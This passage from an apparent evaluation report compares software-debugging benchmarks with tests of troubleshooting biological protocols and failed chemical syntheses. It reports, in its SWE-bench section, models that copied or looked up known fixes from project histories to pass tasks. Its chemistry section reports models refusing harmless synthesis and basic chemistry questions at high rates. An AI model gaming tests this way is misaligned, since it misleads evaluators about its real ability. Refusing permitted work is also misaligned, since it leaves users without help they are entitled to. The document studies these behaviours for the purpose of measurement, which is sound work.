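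A training experiment in the same paper is better evidence that the two scores measure different things. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, was trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only when the repaired program passed its tests. Its pass rate rose from 36.5% to 55.1%, but its precision fell from 35.8% to 30.0%. With an added reward for precision and recall, the model reached almost the same pass rate, 55.3%, but its precision was 64.9%, a difference between the two trained models that pass rates alone would miss.

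Precision does not measure diagnosis, though, because a model may rewrite half the program without knowing which line is wrong, or it may find the line and edit the code around it as well. In the run where its precision was 51.0%, Qwen3.6-27B fixed 72.6% of the bugs, so it was often making necessary and unnecessary edits together. Zhan and colleagues also checked how often models' written reasoning quoted every faulty line in the program. A 9-billion-parameter model trained only on passing tests did so in 78% of tasks and had a precision of 41.7%, while one trained for precision did so in 71% and had a precision of 67.9%. The less precise model's reasoning usually quoted the faulty lines, even though the model went on to edit many others.

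Zhan and colleagues also gave models 1,512 correct programs and told them to fix the bugs. These programs serve the same purpose as a blank in a PCR, because any bug the model reports must be a false alarm. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, left only 48.0% of the programs unchanged and broke 9.3% of them. Models made some of these changes because the prompt implied that there were bugs. When the prompt said there might be no bug, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left 74.0% of the programs unchanged, up from 39.7%. A debugging test in which every program has a bug can't detect a model's tendency to change correct code.

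### Explaining what went wrong

The most direct way to test diagnosis is to ask a model for the cause of a problem. OpenAI-Proof Q&A, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), does this with 20 problems from the company's own research and engineering, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day. They include unexpected drops in performance, strange measurements during model training, and subtle bugs in code. The model gets access to the code and the records of the affected runs, and has one attempt to explain the cause.

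A model that rewrote the whole program would get no credit on this test unless it could also say what had been wrong. The faults are ones that real teams struggled with, so the test avoids the concern that planted errors don't resemble natural ones.

But the evaluator can't test an explanation by running it, so a person or another model has to compare it with the known cause. OpenAI's description leaves out how this is done. A lenient marker might accept an answer that lists five possible causes, one of them right. The test is also so small that each problem is worth five percentage points, and a score of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made meaningful gains over GPT-5.1, but a gain of one or two problems could easily be luck. The problems are internal to the company, so outsiders can't check them.

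### Faulty tests and leaked answers

In 2026 OpenAI found serious defects in two of the most widely used public tests. It first examined 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious problems. In 35.5% of the tasks, the unit tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 18.8%, they checked for things the issue never mentioned. The task about the missing root is one of these. The developers' original change fixed three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the issue described only one.

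OpenAI found 82 of the 138 tasks it audited to be faulty, or 16.4% of the full 500. If all the unaudited tasks are sound, a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room to measure improvement.

Leaked answers made this worse. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models for memorized answers, and all three reproduced specific details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. A memorized fix is not evidence of diagnosis, because the model can produce it without looking for the fault.

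OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, but had withdrawn that recommendation by July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Reviewers using AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers counted 249.

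Some of these defects lower scores and others raise them. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, above the limit of roughly 70% that would apply if models always failed broken tasks. Part of the excess may come from tests that accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks.

Copying may account for more of it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. According to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026), Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the history was sealed and web access was restricted. If these second-hand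 numbers are right, the model could solve most of the tasks it had copied, but the original score couldn't have shown that.

### Current models

PDB still distinguishes between current models, although pass rates are getting high. Zhan and colleagues tested several models from 2026. The last row of the table shows Qwen3.6-27B after they trained it with the added reward for precision and recall.

| Model | Tasks passed | Edit precision | Bugs fixed (recall) | Correct programs left alone |
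|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 61.5% | 87.9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.0% | 53.5% | 82.5% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76.1% | 57.8% | 80.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 75.3% | 55.3% | 78.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72.9% | 49.8% | 74.1% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained for precision | 79.3% | 79.2% | 86.7% | 45.8% |

The strongest general model repairs nearly nine bugs in ten, so recall and pass rate have limited room to improve. Precision and scores on correct programs have much more room, but they depend heavily on training and prompting. A developer could raise them a lot without making the model any better at working out causes.

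PDB has fewer faulty tests than SWE-bench, by its developers' estimate. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* estimates that 1.85% of wrong repairs pass its tests. It is harder to rule out that models saw the underlying programs in training, because these come from public coding tests. A model that had memorised the original program could restore it and get full marks on every measure, including precision.

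### The closest match to laboratory diagnosis

Of these tests, OpenAI-Proof Q&A is the most like diagnosing a failed experiment. The model starts from a result that looks wrong, and the fault could be in the code, the data or the settings. Repeating a large training run is slow and expensive, as is often true of experiments, so the model has to learn as much as it can from the existing records. It must then identify a cause, as it must in ProtocolQA2.

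The match is far from perfect, because the model can read the code that produced the bad result, whereas no protocol describes everything that happens in a PCR tube. The problems also require specialised knowledge of how to train AI models, so a weak correlation with laboratory scores would not rule out a shared skill.

With only 20 private problems, the test is also of little use to an outside evaluator who wants to compare many models. A practical alternative is to adapt the programs in PDB. The evaluator could show the model a program, its intended behavior and its wrong output, then ask it to identify the one faulty line and explain how that line produced the output, without running the code. This is nearly the format of a planted-error protocol question, so differences in format would explain less of any gap between the two scores. The faults should be errors of logic, because a syntax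 error such as a missing bracket can stop a program from running but wouldn't affect a PCR.

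## Measuring troubleshooting of biological protocols

Most biology troubleshooting tests ask the model to state explicitly what went wrong, which software debugging tests tend not to do. The value of a score depends on who chose the faults, what information the model sees, and how the marker treats a partly correct answer.

| Test | Source of the faults | What the model receives | What it must return |
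|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA2 | Experts changed a detail in each protocol | The protocol and a failed result | The step at fault and the change that fixes it |
| TroubleshootingBench | Experts wrote error scenarios for protocols they had used | The protocol and the scenario | The error and its correction |
| SecureBio's virology questions | Experts wrote the scenarios | A description, often with an image | Every true statement in a list |
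| LabCompiler, planted errors | One defect added to a sound protocol | The goal and the protocol, but no failed result | The type of error and a corrected protocol |
| LabCompiler, natural errors | Mistakes in protocols by student teams | The same | The same |
| BenchBench-Protocol | Changes that scientists made to published protocols | A scientist's question, the protocol and web access | A written answer with reasons |

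### ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and the virology questions

ProtocolQA appeared in 2024 as a multiple-choice section of LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2. Each question contains a published protocol with a planted error, describes the poor result and lists several possible fixes. OpenAI's version and ProtocolQA2 are both open-ended, so the model has to propose the fix itself.

Removing the answer options makes the test harder but more useful. Suppose a question about the failed PCR offers four changes to the protocol, which are lowering the annealing temperature, doubling the water, leaving out the enzyme, and freezing the reaction overnight. A student who knows very little can find the answer by rejecting the last three as absurd. Without any options, she has to think of lowering the temperature herself, as she would in the laboratory.

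A model that has memorised a published protocol can find the planted change by comparing the two versions, even when the question requires an open answer. In the same way, it can restore a program it has memorised. TroubleshootingBench reduces this risk by using unpublished protocols from scientists' own practice, which are also more likely to include tacit knowledge.

The test has only 156 questions, so a model scoring near the 36.4% expert threshold has a standard error of about 4 percentage points if the questions are independent. They probably aren't, since each protocol supplies three of them. If a model always got all three right or all three wrong, the standard error would be nearly 7 points. The threshold is also rough, because the 80th percentile of 12 experts depends mainly on the third- and fourth-best scores. One more strong scientist on the panel could have raised the threshold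 noticeably. Evaluators should also avoid comparing it with a median from another test, since a model can outscore the typical expert long before it outscores four experts in five.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the virology questions. They use images as well as text, so the model has to interpret some of the evidence itself. In the multi-select form, the model must choose every true statement in a list and no false ones. Someone guessing at random on five statements would get all five right one time in 32, compared with one time in four on an ordinary four-option question. A score of 25% on the multi-select form is therefore well above chance.

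A model may also score low on virology because its developer deliberately removed relevant knowledge from its training data. OpenAI, for example, filtered harmful biosecurity text out of the training data for its gpt-oss models. A model trained this way could still be good at troubleshooting in general. Routine molecular biology is a better test of whether troubleshooting skill is shared across fields, because developers have no reason to filter it and models are less likely to refuse questions about it.

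### Finding errors without a symptom

*LabCompiler*'s test has 2,000 protocols with one planted error apiece, 500 for each of four error types. It gives the model the experiment's goal and steps but no failed result, so the task is closer to proofreading than to diagnosis, because the model has no symptom to help it rule out causes.

The model earns one score for naming the type of error and another for repairing it. Two language models give each repair 2 points if it fully resolves the error, 1 if it has a minor omission or inaccuracy, and 0 otherwise. The developers then convert the average to a scale of 0 to 100. A repair score of 50 could therefore mean that the model fixed half of the protocols completely or all of them partly.

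The table shows Claude Opus 5's scores, except in the last column, which comes from a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That experiment compared a single attempt at each repair with a loop that checked the draft against the original protocol and sent it back for revision.

| Planted error | Example | Opus 5 named the type | Opus 5 repair score | Gain in repair score from repeated checking |
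|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter or reagent | Incubation at 4°C instead of 37°C | 79.4% | 61.2 | +9.1 |
| Steps that disagree | Reagents for a different number of samples | 54.4% | 56.2 | +10.4 |
| Missing step | No step to stop a reaction before washing | 78.4% | 38.9 | +1.7 |
| Vague instruction | "An appropriate amount of buffer" | 47.4% | 25.3 | +3.3 |

Opus 5 usually recognised that a step was missing but was much worse at restoring it. To do that, a model has to know what the step was and supply details that are no longer in the text. By contrast, when steps contradict each other, a model can often find the conflict by comparing one part of the protocol with another.

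Low scores on vague instructions are harder to interpret. If the protocol no longer states the amount of buffer, several amounts might work, and the most sensible response may be to ask the scientist. A judge comparing that response with a reference answer of 500 µL could still mark the defect as unresolved. LabCompiler itself leaves such ambiguities to a person when there isn't enough evidence to resolve them.

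Repeated checking is a matter of method, so the last column roughly shows where method helps. Checking helped most with steps that disagree and least with missing steps, as the mixed hypothesis predicts. However, it helped nearly as much with wrong parameters as with steps that disagree, even though correcting a parameter often requires knowledge of biology. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have known many of the correct values and overlooked the errors on its first attempt. The experiment used only 100 protocols of each type, so small differences between the gains could be due to chance.

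LabCompiler's developers also gave the system a memory of lessons from 400 solved cases, without changing the underlying model. Jonassen and Hung describe human troubleshooters relying on earlier cases in a similar way. The system's average repair score rose from 46.9 to 54.0, which suggests that the model's original training had not supplied all the useful knowledge. But the solved cases contained the same four types of planted error as the test, so part of the improvement may have come from learning which errors to expect.

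The system was also tested on 259 natural errors from iGEM teams. With the memory, it identified the error type correctly in 76.8% of these protocols, up from 54.4%, and its repair score rose from 45.8 to 55.5. The lessons therefore also helped with errors that nobody had planted, though they improved identification more than repair.

Comparing results on natural and planted errors also directly tests whether the planted ones are unrealistic. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used without the rest of the system, identified 50.8% of the planted errors and 43.6% of the natural ones. Its repair score was 35.9 on the planted errors and 39.5 on the natural ones, so the planted errors were not clearly easier. But the experts found the natural errors by reading protocols, and kept only those with an identifiable main defect and a defensible correction. The collection therefore excludes mistakes that look fine in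 the written protocol and show up only when the experiment fails.

The automatic marking seems reasonable on average. Experts rescored 30% of the answers without seeing the judges' marks, and the average scores differed by less than two points. Individual answers could still be marked wrongly, though, because marks that are too high on some answers and too low on others can cancel out in the average.

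### Changes that scientists made

*BenchBench-Protocol* uses scientists' real changes to protocols instead of planted errors. Its developers compared published protocols with versions that scientists had modified on Benchling, a platform for laboratory work, for their own experiments. They turned each difference into a question and a rubric for a good answer. At least two reviewers with PhDs and laboratory experience checked each of the 149 tasks.

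A language model gives each criterion in the rubric a score s of 0, 1 or 2, and the criterion's weight w reflects its importance. The overall score is:

score = Σ(w × s) / (2 × Σw)

Suppose the rubric for the failed PCR gave a weight of 3 to lowering the annealing temperature and 1 to including a blank. An answer that fully covered the temperature (2 points) but omitted the blank (0 points) would score (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (2 × 4), or 75%. The model would get credit for the main correction but lose some for neglecting the consequences.

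Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% (95% confidence interval 56.8% to 61.5%), and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. No experts took the test, so we can't tell whether a working scientist would score above or below 59.2%. The developers chose difficult tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models compared, marked the answers.

Refusals scored zero, which may have favoured Opus 5. According to Anthropic's system card, the model has one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models.

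Only 29 of the 149 tasks are mainly about troubleshooting. Others involve auditing a plan, interpreting a measurement or keeping records, so the overall score measures general protocol work, much as SWE-bench measures general software engineering. To study shared troubleshooting skill, an evaluator would need to score the 29 tasks separately, which makes the margin of error much wider.

When the developers examined where models failed, they found that models were relatively good at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion, but worse when they needed an expert's sense of which approach was most likely to work. The developers suggest this may explain the weaker results on troubleshooting. In terms of the PCR calculation, the models could update on a result but started with poor prior probabilities. This would support the domain-knowledge hypothesis, although the developers describe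 their analysis as heuristic.

Models that did better overall tended to do better across areas of biology, instead of each having its own strengths, which also suggests a general ability. But these areas are all laboratory biology, so the result doesn't show that the same models would lead in software.

Opus 5's answers also varied between attempts. Choosing the best of ten answers to each question would raise its average to about 75%. The developers could pick the best answer because they had the rubric, whereas a scientist with ten plausible suggestions would have to judge them herself or test them in the laboratory.

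### Where one agent went wrong

Overall scores don't show why a model fails, but *Operon-S1* includes an analysis of wrong answers to ProtocolQA2. Its developers ran an agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with and without a controller, on 62 of the questions, about 17 times each. The agent got 780 of 1,060 answers right (74%).

The agent gave 191 of its 280 wrong answers on 14 of the 62 questions. It was wrong about 80% of the time on those 14 and about 11% of the time on the other 48. If all 62 had been equally hard, the worst 14 would have had only about 100 of the wrong answers by chance. Most failures were therefore repeated failures on particular questions, which careless slips can't explain.

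The agent may have lacked a fact that the 14 protocol questions required, or something in them may have triggered the same reasoning mistake every time. The questions could also be faulty. OpenAI examined tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model repeatedly failed and found serious problems in well over half of them. Experts should review the protocol questions, which would take a day or two, before anyone interprets the results as evidence about biology.

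In one version of the experiment, the controller asked the agent to recheck its work before submitting an answer, but this didn't help. Across the 125 questions, 9 answers changed from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong, compared with the agent's usual performance. The average effect was zero, with an interval of about 6 percentage points either way. LabCompiler's loop may have done better because it gave specific feedback on each draft and could repeat up to 12 times, while this agent got at most one recheck.

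Misreading doesn't seem to be the main problem either. The developers considered checking whether the step cited in each answer matched the protocol's text, but found this did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A model can quote the protocol accurately and still identify the wrong part as the cause of the problem, just as models in Zhan and colleagues' debugging experiments could quote the faulty lines and then make unnecessary edits.

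The developers list several kinds of diagnostic error. They say the first three in the table below account for most of the wrong answers, but they don't report how often each kind occurred. This report classifies the errors as method or knowledge based on its interpretation of the developers' short descriptions.

| What the agent did | Likelier failure | Why this is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed a conspicuous but standard setting or step | Knowledge: an expert would recognise it as normal | The agent may have known this but stopped at the first suspicious detail |
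| Placed the fault at the wrong step | Unclear | Poor reasoning and missing knowledge can both lead to the wrong step |
| Used only part of what the controls showed | Method: the results were available | It may not have known what each control isolates |
| Followed a second oddity in the protocol | Method: it failed to ask which oddity explained the symptom | Recognising a harmless oddity takes experience |
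| Restored the wrong original value | Knowledge: it didn't know the right value | The value might follow from a calculation elsewhere in the protocol |
| Missed an absent or swapped reagent | Knowledge: it didn't know what belonged there | The list of materials might reveal the error to a careful reader |
| Trusted an altered reference value in the document | Method: it didn't test the value against other evidence | Someone who knows the usual value is more likely to doubt it |

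The list fits the mixed hypothesis best, but only loosely. Without counts, we can't tell whether method or knowledge caused more of the failures, and we might move almost any row from one cause to the other if we saw the agent's reasoning.

Evaluators could settle many of these cases by giving the agent one fact and asking again. If it blames a standard incubation time, for example, they could tell it that the time is normal. If the agent then finds the real fault, it was probably missing that piece of knowledge, but if it moves on to the next conspicuous setting, it has a problem with its method.

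An agent that finds the altered temperature in a protocol but suggests 30°C instead of 37°C has localised the fault but not repaired it. ProtocolQA2 marks this answer wrong, just as it would an answer that blames a different step. Scoring localisation and repair separately, as *RepoDebug* does, would make the comparison with software much more informative.

The concentration of errors also makes it harder to distinguish strong models with this test. If the other half of ProtocolQA2 is similar, about 28 of its 125 questions account for most of the failures. Two good models might differ on only a handful of these, and 13.1% of the questions changed outcome between rounds even with the same agent and settings. Evaluators who want to correlate protocol scores with debugging scores should therefore average several runs.

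### What written questions leave out

Whoever writes a troubleshooting question has already noticed the failure and decided which observations matter. The PCR student has to do both herself. She may see a faint band on her gel (the slab of jelly that separates DNA by length) and wonder whether it is a weak success, contamination or leftover primers. If the question writer reports that "no DNA of the right length appears", the model doesn't have to interpret the gel. SecureBio's images leave some of that interpretation to the model, but the question writer has still chosen which image to show.

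When a test question contains a planted error, the model can also assume that the fault is in the text and search for anything unusual. Of the three possible causes in the PCR calculation, only the wrong annealing temperature would normally appear as an error in the written procedure. If a sound protocol failed because the enzyme had been left out of the freezer over a weekend, reading the protocol would not reveal the cause. Tests that alter a protocol therefore provide little evidence of how well a model diagnoses faults in materials, equipment or technique, where tacit knowledge is likely to matter most.

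Language models can now write planted errors, which makes large tests easier to produce. For *Operon-S1*, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 128 of the 154 protocols used to train one version of the controller, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the rest. Each protocol had four to six faults, each with an observed result and a correction. This method is practical for producing training material, but it would make a poor test of obscure knowledge, because a model can only plant faults that it knows about. Other models trained on similar text would probably know most of them too, so the test would show smaller differences in subject knowledge and make the general-skill hypothesis look stronger than it should.

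Tests that plant an error in every protocol can't detect false alarms, just like debugging tests in which every program has a bug. An evaluator could fix this by including some unaltered protocols and telling the model that the protocol may be correct. A few of these questions could describe a failure caused by a spoiled reagent, so that the right answer is to replace the reagent and leave the protocol unchanged.

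No one carries out the proposed fix, either, so the grader may reject one that would have worked because it differs from the answer key. A fix that matches the key gets full marks even if the student would have struggled to apply it. BenchBench-Protocol's developers acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a model improves results at the bench. The benchmark also gives the model only one turn, so it can't ask which reagents or instruments the scientist has.

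That restriction also means the model doesn't choose what to check next. A model could name the right cause after one reading and still be bad at planning the three experiments that would confirm it.

Evaluators could restore this stage without a laboratory. For the failed PCR, an expert would write down in advance what each of ten plausible checks would show and how many hours each would take. The model would start with only the symptom and request one check at a time. Its score would depend on whether it found the fault and how many hours its checks took. The same format works for the shopping program, where the checks would be printing values and trying inputs. An evaluator could then compare how well a model chooses checks in the two fields, using questions that differ mainly in subject.

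## Measuring the diagnosis of failed chemical syntheses

Comparing all three fields also requires a chemistry test in a similar format. A narrow search of research preprints found no public benchmark that tests whether a model can identify the cause of a failed laboratory synthesis from a description, though it may have missed one. AISI tests troubleshooting in chemistry but withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. The public evidence comes from tests of related skills. The most informative ones measure how well a model predicts whether a reaction will work, which is a different task from explaining why one failed.

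### Failed robots, calculations and analyses

Some AI systems diagnose failures in chemistry, but these are failures of robots, calculations or data analysis. In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well models analyse the mistakes of laboratory robots. They also trained a model to write a diagnosis and recovery instructions from images. When it supervised robots in real time, the robots' task success rate rose by 4 to 16 percentage points. But this kind of diagnosis may require little knowledge of reactions, because a robot that drops a flask has failed regardless of what the flask contained.

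*AutoDFT* (2026) describes agents that run density functional theory calculations, which estimate the energy of a material from its electrons. GPT-5.2 had to attempt a recovery in 71 runs and brought 31 (44%) to a stable answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recovered five of eight, but the rates are hard to compare because Gemini ran into far fewer problems. The work resembles software debugging, since the agent can change a setting and run the calculation again.

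The agent in *TSBench* (2026) searches for transition states, the highest-energy arrangements that atoms pass through during a reaction. When its guesses fail, it checks whether the starting structure was malformed before attributing the failure to the proposed mechanism. A careful chemist would also rule out a bad measurement before abandoning a theory. But the agent's reactions are simulated, so they can't fail for physical reasons such as a damp flask or an old reagent.

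In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026), an agent was given 20 light-absorption measurements that the standard software could not analyse. It recovered 16 by adjusting the software's settings within fixed limits, and reported no value for the other four because it would have been unreliable. The experiments themselves had worked, so again there was no failed reaction to explain.

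### Why tests of failed syntheses are scarce

Chemists publish few of their failures. A chemist who gets a 5% yield, changes the solvent and gets 85% is likely to report only the second attempt. Patents are a major source of public reaction data, but they contain mostly successes and sometimes leave out parts of the procedure (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026, *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*).

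Even successful reactions can be poorly recorded. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry benchmark built partly from a large public database of reactions. The database listed palladium, a metal catalyst, as a solvent in thousands of reactions and gave conflicting conditions for 52,940 others. It is hard to write a fair question about an error in a procedure when the correct procedure is uncertain.

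Chemists also seldom confirm the cause of a failure. To do so, they would have to repeat the synthesis with only the suspected condition changed, and *ChemWorld* (2026) notes that limited samples, limited access to instruments and slow experiments restrict such repeats. A chemist who changes three things and gets a good yield has little reason to spend another week finding out which one mattered. Without a confirmed cause, an evaluator can't check whether an AI's diagnosis is correct.

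Biology evaluators avoid this problem by planting an error that is certain to ruin the experiment. The same approach would work for textbook chemistry, such as an esterification with too little acid. It is riskier for less familiar reactions because chemists generally can't work out a reaction's result by reasoning alone, as Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) observe in *onepot-Bench 0*. The question writer would have to run the altered reaction to be sure that it failed.

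Refusals are a further obstacle to measurement. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, who work at a company with an automated synthesis laboratory, asked models how to make 50 harmless molecules. At high reasoning effort, Muse Spark 1.1 refused 96% of the requests, not counting those it neither answered nor cleanly refused. Claude Fable 5 refused 39% and Claude Opus 5 refused none. Fable 5 also refused 75 of 800 basic questions, such as how many rings a molecule contains. It scored 87.5% on those questions with refusals marked wrong, and 96.4% when Opus 5 answered the ones it refused. A request to diagnose a failed synthesis would probably trigger similar refusals, because it also involves explaining how to make a named molecule.

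There is also less demand for a chemistry test if developers use biological tests to stand for both fields, as OpenAI does.

### Predicting whether a reaction will work

The table compares the tasks in onepot-Bench 0 and Crucible that come closest to troubleshooting with a true test of diagnosis.

| Task | What the model receives | What it must return | Nearest part of troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|
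| onepot-Bench 0, outcomes | Ingredients and conditions | Whether the reaction worked | Predicting what a check would show |
| onepot-Bench 0, catalysts | Two reactions that differ only in the catalyst | The catalyst that worked | Choosing a repair |
| Crucible, yields | Ingredients and conditions | The yield | Predicting what a check would show |
| Crucible, optimisation | A list of possible conditions and a limited number of experiments | The best conditions it has tested | Choosing checks and verifying a repair |
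| A test of diagnosis | A failed reaction and its measured yield | The cause | Locating the fault |

For the outcome task, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko chose 80 reactions from each of eight classes. Half of the reactions had worked in their own laboratory, so guessing would score 50%. They compared 12 language models with a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that adds up weighted features of a reaction to estimate its chance of success. The formula averaged 76%, and the best language model, Opus 5, averaged 65%.

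In seven of the eight classes, the formula beat every language model, by 2 to 17 percentage points. The exception was Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, which uses palladium to join a nitrogen atom to a ring of carbon atoms. Opus 5 scored 70% there and the formula 68%, but that is a difference of about two reactions out of 80 and could easily be luck. Opus 5 did not do better with more reasoning, averaging 65% at low effort and 62% at high effort.

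The comparison favors the formula, because the company trained it, but not the language models, on results from its own laboratory. The formula could learn which reactions tend to fail with that equipment and by that laboratory's definition of success. This makes the result more relevant to the domain-knowledge hypothesis. The formula has no diagnostic method, yet training on similar reactions was enough for it to beat models that can reason at length. An evaluator could test this explanation by giving the language models a few hundred of the laboratory's earlier results and repeating the comparison.

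Most models outside the Claude family also predicted success too often. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 50% on one class at every level of effort, which is what a model would score by predicting that every reaction works. Training data with few failures could produce this bias, though the benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

The catalyst task is closer to troubleshooting. It has 95 pairs of reactions, and the two reactions in each pair differ only in the catalyst, which worked in one and failed in the other. No model was significantly better than chance at picking the one that worked. But with only 95 pairs, random guessing will often score from 40% to 60%, so the test could miss a modest ability. The task also reveals that the catalyst made the difference, which a chemist with a failed reaction would have to find out.

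### A yield of 0.5%

In Crucible's yield task, models predict the percentage yield of 50 reactions instead of answering yes or no. A prediction is correct if it is within 10 percentage points of the measured yield. Predicting 83% for every reaction would score 26%. The best of the 14 models on this task also scored 26%, and the strongest model overall, GLM-5.3, scored 18%. For reactions that yielded less than 20%, only one of 140 predictions was correct. Crucible tested none of the closed flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so stronger models might do better.

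Liu and colleagues describe one of GLM-5.3's failures in detail. The reaction used a palladium catalyst, and the mixture contained an isoxazole additive. The model considered whether the additive might poison the catalyst (stop it from working), but dismissed the idea as "speculative". It treated the additive as "mostly innocuous" and predicted a yield of 80%, but the measured yield was 0.5%.

Knowing that an additive can poison a catalyst is different from knowing that this one probably will, so the model may have lacked the knowledge it needed rather than failed to use it. In another Crucible task based on the same kind of coupling, changing only the additive reduced the yield from 49% to zero, while several other additives gave between 33% and 45%. A model needs fairly specific knowledge to tell these additives apart.

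A flawed method could still explain part of the failure. GLM-5.3 had no evidence that the additive was harmless, and it could have considered why chemists had included an unusual ingredient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made a similar mistake on a related reaction. It first estimated a yield of 80% to 95%. Even after noting that some additives in similar experiments had reduced the yield to zero, it answered 88%, when the measured yield was 1%.

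The scoring rule makes these answers harder to interpret. Suppose a model assigns a 20% chance to the additive poisoning the catalyst and an 80% chance to a high yield. Its best single answer is still a high yield, because a compromise such as 60% would probably be wrong in both cases. A model that accounts for the risk can therefore give the same answer as one that doesn't. Asking for the probability of a yield below 20% would distinguish the two models.

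The same beliefs could also lead to a good diagnosis. Suppose the probability of a near-zero yield is 0.9 if the additive poisons the catalyst and 0.05 if it doesn't. Observing a near-zero yield then raises the probability of poisoning from 20% to 82% by Bayes' rule. A model can therefore mispredict the yield and still identify the cause once the result is known. A logistic regression, on the other hand, may predict failures well without being able to explain any of them.

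The low scores on this task seem more likely to come from missing knowledge. All 14 models did badly, and those that were better at chemistry overall were no better at predicting yields. An evaluator could test this explanation on the published case by telling GLM-5.3 that this additive sharply reduces yields with similar catalysts. If it still predicted 80%, its method would be at fault.

Models may do better when textbooks explain the reason for a poor yield. For example, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next predicted a 15% yield for a reaction that gave 22%. It had identified that the palladium had no ligand, a molecule that attaches to the metal and changes how it behaves, and that one ingredient was too unreactive for the reaction to work well without a ligand.

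### Making a diagnosis test from existing data

Crucible's sources suggest a fairly easy way to build the missing test. In high-throughput experiments, robots run hundreds of small reactions and record both low and high yields. Many of these reactions differ in only one condition, so the data already include the controls a chemist would need to confirm the cause of a low yield.

In one of Crucible's examples, a reaction yielded 84.6% in a mixture of water and tetrahydrofuran, a common solvent. With the same catalyst and base but acetonitrile in place of tetrahydrofuran, it yielded 10.2%. An evaluator could describe the second reaction, give its yield and ask which single condition to change. The recorded data would show how much a new solvent helps and whether a different base or ligand would have worked equally well.

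Such a test would miss faults caused by things the robots did not vary, such as a spoiled reagent or product lost in washing. The published results might also have been in the models' training data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro guessed which study its yield question came from and searched the computer for the data, but found nothing. Using unpublished results from a company laboratory would reduce this risk.

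### Choosing experiments and learning from the results

Crucible's optimisation task already uses data from high-throughput experiments in a different way. The agent chooses a set of conditions, receives the yield that chemists measured for them, and uses it to choose the next experiment. If y is the best yield the agent finds, r the best that random choices would be expected to find with the same number of experiments, and m the best in the whole data set, then:

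score = (y − r) / (m − r)

A negative result counts as zero.

MiMo-V2.6-Flash had 20 experiments to explore 384 combinations. It tried most of the ligands first, found that one gave far higher yields than the rest, then varied the base and the solvent. It reached a yield of 84.6%, the highest in the data, and scored 1. Chemists don't usually recommend that ligand for this type of reaction, so it was reasonable to expect another to work better until the experiments showed otherwise.

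GLM-5.3-Flash started well on another data set, dropping its initial assumption about the best ligand when its first results contradicted it. It then rejected one of the three bases after comparing it with another using only one additive, and ran its 13 remaining experiments with a single other base. The four best combinations in the data all used the rejected base. The agent reached 49.2%, slightly less than random choices would be expected to find, and scored zero.

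The agent used a flawed method, assuming that a base that did poorly with one additive would do poorly with all of them. Eliminating possible causes one at a time has a similar weakness when a system has several faults. MiMo-V2.6-Flash also varied one condition at a time, but for its reaction this happened to lead to the best result.

Ling-3.0-Flash ranked first in optimisation but twelfth of 14 models overall. In reactions that join two carbon rings, the three best models overall usually started with well-regarded ligands and rarely tried triphenylphosphine, a simpler ligand that gave the highest average yield in most of those tasks. Their knowledge of the literature may have narrowed their search too early. In a troubleshooting test, a model with the same habit would test the most likely cause several times before considering the others.

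### What the tools add

Liu and colleagues also ran the whole benchmark with the models' tools switched off. Every model's score fell by about half or more.

| Model | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.545 | 0.239 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.540 | 0.212 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.527 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.404 | 0.129 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.306 | 0.153 |

Some of the loss is automatic, because an agent without tools can't run experiments and so must score zero on the optimisation tasks. Those are only 50 of the 1,078 tasks, though. On many others, the tools do things that are hard for a model to do from memory, such as calculating energies, checking whether a proposed molecule has the right formula, and searching thousands of possible routes to a product. The scores cover all the tasks together, so they don't show how much the tools helped with any one of them.

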